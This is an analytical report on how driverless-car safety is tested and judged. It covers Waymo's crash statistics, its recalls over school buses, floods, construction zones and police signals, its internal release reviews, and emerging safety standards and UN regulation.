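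Crash counts can mislead even for a single company. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the number of crashes per mile fell.

Baidu runs robotaxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, where the US reporting rules don't apply. Comparing its cars with the drivers around them would require Chinese data on both. The crash rate of Teslas running Full Self-Driving under human supervision reflects both the software and the person correcting it, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

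Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage reports by month and location, with separate totals for supervised and driverless operation. They also doubt that anyone can keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

The main argument against concentrating on corner cases also comes from crash records. Liu and colleagues write that over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic driving skills as well as rare events.

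The figure is cited to *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which doesn't state it. The paper does report that about 5% of automated vehicle crashes happened near roadworks or an earlier incident, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Excluding both groups leaves about 93%, which may be the source of the claim. "Ordinary" would then include bad weather, since only 73% of the crashes happened in clear conditions.

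Of the 2,100 crashes Abdel-Aty and Ding collected, 1,001 involved Level 2 cars, which a human has to supervise. A human was also driving in 72% of the 67 crashes in which a Level 4 car ran into the back of another vehicle. The 90% figure therefore covers a mixture of automated, supervised and manual driving.

For its main analysis, one study matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at similar places and times. Among these crashes, the odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated cars, and the odds that the car was turning were about twice as high.

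These ratios compare one set of crashes with another, so they don't show how dangerous the cars are per mile. In an invented example, human drivers have 95 crashes by day and 5 at dusk, while automated cars covering the same miles have 10 by day and 3 at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is 5.7, even though the automated cars had fewer crashes at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that crash totals can't be compared directly because the miles driven differ, but they conclude that automated cars are generally safer in most situations, which their design can't establish.

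The 90% figure has the same weakness, because most driving also happens in ordinary conditions. If 99% of miles were ordinary and 93% of crashes happened on them, the remaining 1% of miles would have more than seven times the crash rate. Readers can't tell from the share of crashes whether unusual conditions are a weak point without knowing how many miles the cars drove in them.

Many of the crashes also reveal little about the car's driving. In the IIHS sample, 78% of the 736 crashes were too minor to report to the police, and the automated car was stationary in 58%. Among the 159 more serious crashes, the automated car was the likely or possible main cause in only 14%. If another driver hits the car while it waits at a red light, the crash adds to the total for ordinary conditions, but neither a better response to rare events nor better basic skills would have prevented it.

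Crash forms also miss many corner cases. They record the weather, the light and the type of manoeuvre, but not that a pedestrian wore an unusual colour or that two cars reached a roundabout in the particular positions that cause a failure. The fault that left Autoware stuck in a roundabout would have appeared on a form as dry weather, daylight and an ordinary car. Some crashes recorded under ordinary conditions may therefore have involved a rare combination of circumstances.

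Liu and colleagues are right that a car can fail at everyday tasks, though Autoware's results are better evidence for this than the 90% figure. That figure doesn't show that rare events matter less than developers think, and Liu and colleagues also look for unknown failures in their own Driving Intelligence Test.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet many difficult situations, and that its crash rate would be higher if they couldn't handle them. This argument holds for common hazards, such as a driver running a red light, but is much weaker for rare ones. If a hazard came up once in 50 million miles and caused an injury every time, it would have produced about five of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Eliminating those crashes would improve Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes by only about half a percentage point.

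Crash counts leave out some failures. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause a death without touching anything, and one that runs a red light may happen not to hit anything. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count such vehicles among those involved. For example, it would leave out a crash in which a cyclist swerved into a van to avoid a robotaxi that had stopped suddenly.

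The totals also combine many versions of the software. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs to know how that version will behave, and a fault introduced last month would hardly change an average over 271 million miles. Waymo says, reasonably, that dividing the miles by version would leave too little data for firm conclusions. The record is also a limited guide to new places, because it includes no appreciable snow and its crash comparisons cover only surface streets.

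A driverless fleet's crash record comes too late to inform the first decision to remove the driver. The current human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo had driven only about 10 million rider-only miles by the end of 2023, just over three years after opening its driverless service to the public. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the whole fleet could cover 14 million in less than a month, but passengers and other road users would be exposed to any new fault during that time.

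## Recalls and incidents: the situations that testing missed

Crash rates don't count a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, but a recall report may describe it. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, the road safety regulator, what went wrong and how it will fix it. A robotaxi recall usually means new software or new limits on where the cars drive, rather than a trip to a garage. Manufacturers write these reports themselves, so Waymo's filings give the company's own account. Investigators, school districts and journalists have added details.

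### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver retracts the arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the side of such a bus from a side street and stopped. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

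According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, the cars detected school buses and slowed or stopped for them. But Waymo had also designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room.

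The rule about priority vehicles was older and hadn't caused this behaviour before. Re-running old scenarios is meant to catch such side effects, but the filing doesn't describe the tests that the August release had passed. A test could have caught the fault only if it ran long enough for the car to start moving again and counted that movement as a failure even though the car hit nothing.

By 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but violations continued after the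 update was complete. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January, the latest on 12 January.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different cause for the violation on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

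This could have happened even if the November repair worked perfectly. Koopman had worried that a car might not request help when it should. This car requested help, but acted on a single wrong answer when it could safely have kept waiting. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so being better than the average driver near school buses may be a low standard.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects investigations, asked the company by email whether it had done so or planned to. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., while the bus was picking up children, so Waymo was still driving in Austin during those hours.

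In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

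NHTSA's finding shows that the repair didn't end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If twice as many incidents came after the repair as before it, the weekly rate would still have halved, even though the fleet was growing. The lack of citations since March is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it.

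### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. One likely reason is that most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road could cause rear-end collisions. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for a deep puddle but not for water that may be impassable, because the car still drives into the flood and may lose control.

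A particular software release introduced the school bus fault, but the flood recall covers 3,791 cars with systems going back to March 2022. The weakness may therefore have been present for up to four years before a car encountered a flood that exposed it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. This made a car less likely to reach a flood but didn't change what it would do there. NHTSA's letter to Waymo dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the final remedy as still under development. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service later that month because of trouble with floods. That suggests the restrictions hadn't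 been enough.

### Freeway lanes closed for construction

Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee, which reviews such events, restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

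NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have occurred together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards than to staying out of the zone. One passenger, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said the car "started freaking out" as several lanes merged. Software that gives too little weight to the cones can rate an empty lane beside merging traffic as the safer choice, even though the lane is empty because people are working there.

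Waymo stopped driving on freeways and, in the second half of June, updated 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

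The date of that last incident determines whether the update had already failed. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. The filing's entry for 9 November may describe a separate event, or one of the dates may be wrong.

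The California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the agency gave as its reason that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

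On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars over the closed lanes, with no permanent repair ready. It said these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The first incident on the new list came about 14 weeks after the June repair. Waymo may find that the autumn incidents had a different cause than the earlier ones, but the danger to road workers was the same.

### Police directing traffic

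California's ban also followed an incident during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how a Waymo car tried to drive past. According to Rivers, it briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. The first traffic break Hogan encountered confused him, but he guessed from the flashing lights that he should slow down and stay behind. A car needs a similar way to recognise an instruction that no sign or traffic rule states.

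Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, also covering 4,488 cars, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The software presumably treated the instruction to stop as over once it could no longer detect the officer, whereas a human driver would remember it.

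A battery could contain many tests with a police officer at a junction and still miss this fault if none of them has a van pass between the officer and the car. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, so it's too early to tell whether the repair will keep working.

### The San Francisco power cut and the Cruise crash

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo suspended its service that evening and later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate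 less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each request help once every five hours, and each answer takes a minute. On average, three or four assistants are busy at any moment. If a power cut makes every car request help once every ten minutes, the fleet needs 100 assistants. A test with one car, one dark traffic signal and a prompt answer would miss this failure, which appears only when many cars need help at the same time.

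In the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service, the car also responded in a way that would have suited other circumstances. On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over, so it dragged her about 20 feet. A test that ended when the robotaxi hit her would have missed this mistake.

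California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise didn't resume driverless rides, so the repair was never tested in regular service.

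### Detection, decisions and foreseeable hazards

| Case | Did the car detect the hazard? | Mistake | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Yes | Moved off to avoid blocking the bus | More violations, at least one after a remote assistant's error |
| Flooded road | Yes | Slowed but didn't stop | Waymo suspended service in Atlanta over floods |
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | Not always | Missed the closure or gave other hazards more weight | More entries into closed lanes from October |
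| Police hand signals | Yes, until something blocked the view | Apparently didn't stay stopped | Too early to tell |
| Power cut | Yes | Waited too long for confirmation | Needs another large power cut to test it |
| Cruise crash | It detected an impact but not its true direction | Pulled over with a person underneath | Cruise didn't resume driverless service |

Better sensors would not have prevented the school bus or flood failures. Even simulations that skip detection, like Autoware's, could have reproduced both with little effort. But someone would have had to write the scenarios and decide that moving off, or merely slowing down, counted as a failure.

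Most of these cases fall outside Waymo's collision avoidance battery, because a car can pass a school bus, enter a flood or drive along a closed lane without hitting anyone. The recalls are therefore evidence of important gaps in Waymo's other test programmes, whose results it has mostly not published, rather than evidence that the battery measured emergency braking badly.

The hazards were foreseeable. Waymo's lists of driving skills from 2017 included school buses, work zones and police officers directing traffic. Its engineers had also searched their driving logs for people in uniform directing traffic when they built the WOD-E2E benchmark. The developers apparently missed a detail within a familiar situation, such as a bus that stays stopped longer than the software predicts.

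The January 2026 crash in Santa Monica is an exception. A Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car, a kind of conflict that Waymo's battery covers in detail. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

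If the model is accurate, the car reacted very well. But like the battery, the comparison can't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly near a school when children were arriving. NHTSA is also examining that question.

### Once in a million miles

An American who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once every 83 years. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would meet the same situation about four times a week. The company reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars (Claims Journal). If they drove as many miles per car as today's fleet of about 4,500, they would cover roughly 18 million miles a week.

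| How often the situation occurs | At 2 million miles a week (October 2025) | At 4 million miles a week | At 18 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | 2 a week | 4 a week | 18 a week |
| Once in 10 million miles | One every 5 weeks | One every 2½ weeks | Nearly 2 a week |
| Once in 100 million miles | 1 a year | 2 a year | 9 a year |
| Once in 1 billion miles | One in 10 years | One in 5 years | About 1 a year |

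NHTSA reasoned the same way when it opened the school bus investigation. It had a news report of only one incident, in Atlanta, but concluded that earlier ones were likely because the cars drove about 2 million miles a week. Waymo's list of 12 citations later showed that the Atlanta incident was not isolated.

Supervised testing is unlikely to find such problems, because a 100,000-mile campaign has only about a 10% chance of encountering a situation that occurs once in a million miles. After release, the whole fleet reaches a 95% chance of encountering it in less than a week. The public is therefore exposed to many rare hazards at about the same time as the developer first learns of them.

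The table assumes that situations occur independently, but the 13 construction-zone entries in the June recall happened on just three days. If entries had occurred independently at the same average rate, the chance of seven or more on a given day would have been less than one in 10 million. The cars ran the same software and met the same closures, so they made the same mistake. On the standard recall form, Waymo entered 100% for the share of vehicles with the defect.

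An earlier recall, over how the cars predicted the movement of towed vehicles, followed a similar pattern. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake, whereas a human driver's mistake at a road closure makes other drivers more likely to err only if they copy it.

Confirming a repair also takes time. Suppose a failure happens once in a million miles and a repair is meant to make it ten times rarer. By the rule of three, the fleet needs to drive 30 million miles without a failure to confirm that, which takes about seven and a half weeks. Repairs for failures that occur only near school buses, in floods or on freeways may take longer to confirm, because those conditions can be absent for a whole season, as school buses often are in summer.

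### Limits on where the cars may drive

When a repair isn't ready, a developer can narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo did this within a day of the San Antonio flood and has done it repeatedly on freeways. This is quick because the car doesn't need any new capabilities.

Narrow limits depend on knowing where the hazard will be. Planned road closures can go into a map, but crews may move the cones or close another lane, and a flood can form on a road with no record of flooding. The safety engineer Koopman concludes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that temporary restrictions are hard to make work because unexpected situations keep arising. The return of construction-zone incidents in May supports this. A ban on all freeway driving is much more reliable, since Waymo needs to know only which roads are freeways, but Hogan asks what a car would do if police diverted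 it onto one.

Koopman also criticises Waymo for relying on quick fixes in the school bus, flood and construction cases. He argues that the company kept driving after a fix it considered adequate, then had further incidents. He says the recalls came only after prominent news coverage, despite earlier events spread over weeks or months. The construction cases fit this description well, since Waymo resumed some freeway driving after six entries in April and had seven more in May. The flood case fits less well, because Waymo's filing lists only one incident and the company decided on a recall four days later.

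He asks whether moving to end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to repair, but gives no evidence that it has. According to the school bus filing, a change to the software's predictions interfered with a rule about giving way to buses. This suggests a different difficulty, which can also occur in systems built from separate modules.

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as its cars move into more complex conditions. It also says that it voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May and that its cars greatly reduce injury crashes. The lower crash rate is relevant, but it doesn't resolve a complaint about road workers or schoolchildren, because the risk to them makes up only a small part of the overall rate.

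The company's stronger argument is that it repairs its cars quickly. After the school bus fault, it updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, whereas an ordinary recall can leave many privately owned cars unrepaired for years. A mistake by one car can lead to a fix for the whole fleet, but if the company doesn't find the right cause, every car goes on making the same mistake.

### Why recalls can't give a failure rate

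Waymo received its 12 school bus citations over about seven weeks. At 2 million miles a week, that is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But the important rate is violations per stopped school bus, and Waymo hasn't published how many stopped buses its cars met. The rate would be 0.12% if they met 10,000 and 2.4% if they met 500, and higher in either case if some violations brought no citation.

How often failures are discovered also depends on whether a person or camera is there to record them. The bus in the Austin incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and passengers filmed or described some of the freeway incidents. An empty car that drives through a closed lane at night may have no witness outside the company. A city may therefore have more reported violations because Waymo's cars drive worse there, because it has more cameras, or because it has more Waymo cars.

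Counting recalls is a poor way to compare developers. Waymo has far more driverless miles than its American competitors, so it has had more chances to meet rare situations. A company that monitors its cars closely will also find more defects to report.

Recall reports also omit the failures that testing prevented. Suppose one developer's tests catch 95 serious faults before release and miss five, while another's catch five and miss five. Both developers would have five recalls. To tell them apart, an outsider would need records of the faults each developer found before release, and developers rarely publish those records.

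## How test results enter the decision to deploy

At Waymo, executives hold a readiness review to decide whether a software version may drive a particular type of vehicle without a human driver in a given set of places. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* says that new software, major hardware changes, a larger operational design domain (ODD) and the removal of the driver each require such a review, and that removing the driver requires the most detailed one.

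Two later papers by Waymo staff describe the method in more detail. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how the company argues that its process makes the cars safe enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the criteria a release has to meet. Neither paper gives the results of a review or the targets a release had to reach.

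### Twelve criteria

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of each hazard and reduced the risks that exceed a target |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | The car's score against an attentive driver in each group of scenarios |
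| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
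| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Open issues above "very low" risk, and how quickly teams close them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and readiness to suspend them |

The collision avoidance battery supplies one of the twelve criteria. In 2022, Waymo required its car to do at least as well as NIEON, its simulated attentive driver, in all 37 safety groups. The 2025 paper describes minimum scores that vary between groups, so Waymo could demand more than NIEON's performance around children or accept slightly less in minor conflicts between cars. The paper doesn't give the scores, so readers can't tell whether Waymo does either.

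Unlike the battery results, predicted collision risk reflects how often each conflict occurs. Engineers count the crashes and near-crashes from testing and earlier service, then add the crashes that simulation predicts would have happened if a test driver hadn't taken over. They compare the resulting rate with the rate for human drivers.

Some of the criteria can conflict. A car that drives around a stopped school bus breaks a rule of the road, but it also delays other vehicles less, which may improve its record on impeded progress. The review would reveal the problem only if Waymo had chosen to measure how its cars behave around stopped school buses, and had measured enough cases. Waymo released the software with the school bus fault in August 2025, three months after it published these criteria.

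### Who approves a release

Each testing method has a specialist who runs it, proposes its target and reports how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then approves the release or holds it back.

The board has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion takes priority over the others and that a single failing indicator rarely makes the risk unreasonable. They also say that single events have blocked entire deployments in the past, but give no examples.

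Judgement is hard to avoid because the chance of a cyberattack and a poor score with cyclists can't be measured in the same unit. A formula would also let a very good result in one area offset a dangerous one in another. But the board includes the people responsible for engineering and the product, who have reasons to want a release to go ahead. Waymo's main protection against this is that the board approves the targets before it sees the results. This makes it harder to lower a target to suit a disappointing car, though the board still decides how much a missed target matters. A list of the releases the board had delayed, with reasons, would be better evidence of its independence than a description of its procedure.

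### The safety case

The safety case gives the reasons for trusting the review's decision. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the case to be an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The writer starts with a broad claim, splits it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each.

For example, a developer might claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk to children getting off a school bus. For that to be true, a car must recognise the bus, stop, stay stopped until the bus driver retracts the arm, and remain safe if a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer. The developer needs separate evidence for each requirement, and a simulation that ends when the car stops covers only the first two. Writing out the argument this way can help the developer find a missing test before its cars encounter a real school bus.

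Favarò and colleagues divide Waymo's hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, and operational ones from running the service, such as someone getting into a car without permission. For behaviour, they also check that the evidence covers five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
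- whether the car or another road user started the conflict
- whether the task is to obey a rule, stay out of a conflict or escape a collision
- whether all the equipment is working
- whether the measure judges single events or totals.

The battery covers a small part of the possible scenarios. In its tests, another road user always starts the conflict, the self-driving car has to avoid a collision, and all of the car's systems are working. Other methods have to cover cases such as the self-driving car cutting off a cyclist after one of its sensors fails.

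The known weakness of safety cases is that companies write them about their own products. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern that writers assemble a case after the fact from favourable material, and they publish their method partly to counter it. Publishing the method lets outsiders criticise the reasoning, but it does not let them check the evidence.

Aurora, which began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, has published the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. Waymo's case has a branch for each of its twelve criteria, so readers can see which method is responsible for what. Aurora's outline starts from the qualities a safe truck needs, which makes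 it easier to notice a quality that no test supports. Both companies keep most of their evidence internal.

### Four pass rules applied to one car

Developers and regulators use several rules for what counts as safe enough, and the same car can pass one and fail another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new software version drives 100 million miles and has 100 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 400 over the same distance. The car meets 20,000 stopped school buses, illegally drives past 200 of them, and injures a child two of those times (both are included in the 100 crashes). That is one injured child per 10,000 stopped buses, compared with one per 100,000 for human drivers. The car would pass a rule that requires fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers have, but fail a rule that requires it to injure fewer children at stopped school buses than they do.

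| Pass rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than the average human driver | Pass | 100 crashes against 400 |
| As good as an attentive driver in every scenario group | Depends on the groups | School buses may be a small part of a larger group |
| At most one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses | Fail | 10 per 1,000 |
| No unreasonable risk in any type of event | Fail, if school buses count as a type | Children at stopped buses face ten times the human risk |

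The problem is almost invisible in the average. Even if the car injured 300 children at school buses, its total would be 398, still lower than the total for human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds this kind of gap in the law. It notes that UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's rules both use human driving as the baseline, and that it remains unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

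Comparing results by scenario group helps only if the groups are narrow enough. Suppose the battery has 400 pedestrian scenarios, eight of them at school buses. An attentive driver hits someone in 40 scenarios, none of them at a bus. The new car hits someone in 30 of the other scenarios and in all eight at buses. The car does better overall, with 38 collisions to the driver's 40, and the comparison shows that it does worse at school buses only if those eight scenarios have their own group.

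With a ceiling on hazardous behaviour, testers don't have to wait for an injury. This car drives past one stopped bus in 100, so a test with 300 buses would have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. Testers would need 30,000 buses for the same chance of seeing an injury. However, someone has to list the hazardous behaviours first, and the list shouldn't include every illegal manoeuvre, because some, such as crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room, make the road safer.

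The rule against unreasonable risk in any type of event protects small groups best, but it depends most on judgement. If a developer divides driving into thousands of types of event, its car will look worse than a human in some of them by chance alone. Someone has to decide which types matter and how large a difference is unreasonable.

The rules are more useful together. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" acceptance criteria, which apply to the whole risk, from "scenario-based" ones, and builds the safety argument on both. Waymo's twelve criteria also combine both kinds. If a car fails on school buses, the developer could still deploy it but keep it out of school areas while children are travelling. This would keep most of the 300 avoided crashes and remove most of the risk to those children.

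### What the standards ask of a scenario suite

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case has to address but doesn't prescribe a design process or test method. A developer has to argue that its own list of scenarios is good enough for the roads where its cars will drive, and can't satisfy the standard just by running a published list.

ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs when nothing in the system has broken, also requires an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The criterion is the highest acceptable level of risk, and the target is the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion. In the school bus example, the criterion could be at most one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses. By the rule of three, the target would then be about 3,000 stopped buses with no illegal pass.

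The standard also calls for confidence that unknown scenarios won't push the risk over the limit, and a fixed battery can't provide it. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation suits known triggers of failure but gives weaker evidence about unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. One usable measure is how often testing finds something new, as in Waymo's high severity criterion. If ten million miles of driving reveal 40 new dangerous situations and the next ten million reveal 38, the search is far from finished. If the next ten million reveal only two, the developer has a much better argument, at least for roads like those it has driven on.

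ISO 34502, published in 2022, is more specific about where scenarios should come from. It was written for motorways and sorts critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in other traffic, in what the sensors can perceive or in controlling the vehicle. It aims to avoid crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* explains that the developer has to show which crashes are foreseeable, which of them are preventable, and that the car avoids those in every relevant scenario.

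### The UN regulation

The first global rules for driverless cars turn much of this into law. The UN vehicle forum adopted them under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, they form UN Regulation No. 185, and countries that apply it will accept each other's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

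The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* says approval combines audits, simulation, track tests and driving in real traffic. The manufacturer runs most of the tests, and the approval authority examines the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs lists a late amendment that refers to "confirmatory track testing", so assessors can also check results on a track.

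Manufacturers select their own test scenarios, since the regulation doesn't supply a fixed battery. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, they must explain how they find and select these scenarios, which must include normal driving, emergencies and equipment failures. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge whether simulation, track and road tests together cover the foreseeable conditions, including those at the edge of the ODD. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, plays down the value of miles driven, but road tests are still one of the three kinds of evidence.

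A coverage figure can be misleading because the manufacturer proposes how to measure it. Suppose a manufacturer sorts its scenarios by three kinds of weather, three of light, four of road and five of road user, which gives 180 combinations. Testing 162 of them gives 90% coverage. If an assessor then splits each kind of road user in two, such as pedestrians into adults and children, there are 360 combinations, and the same tests might cover only 45%. Neither figure would show that the tests left out a bus that stayed stopped for three minutes.

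The human standard is also open to interpretation. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it applies the "competent and careful driver" standard, either by using a simulated reference driver or by describing good behaviour. This flexibility suits different countries and designs, but two companies could pass even if one's standard was much harder to meet than the other's. For example, four models of an attentive driver differed by a factor of two in how often they crashed in the same cut-ins.

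The rules will change as authorities gain experience. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029. The international motoring federation FIA calls the regulations a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### National and regional rules

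The EU has approved fully automated vehicles since 2022, but has capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. The original rules require both tests and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h.

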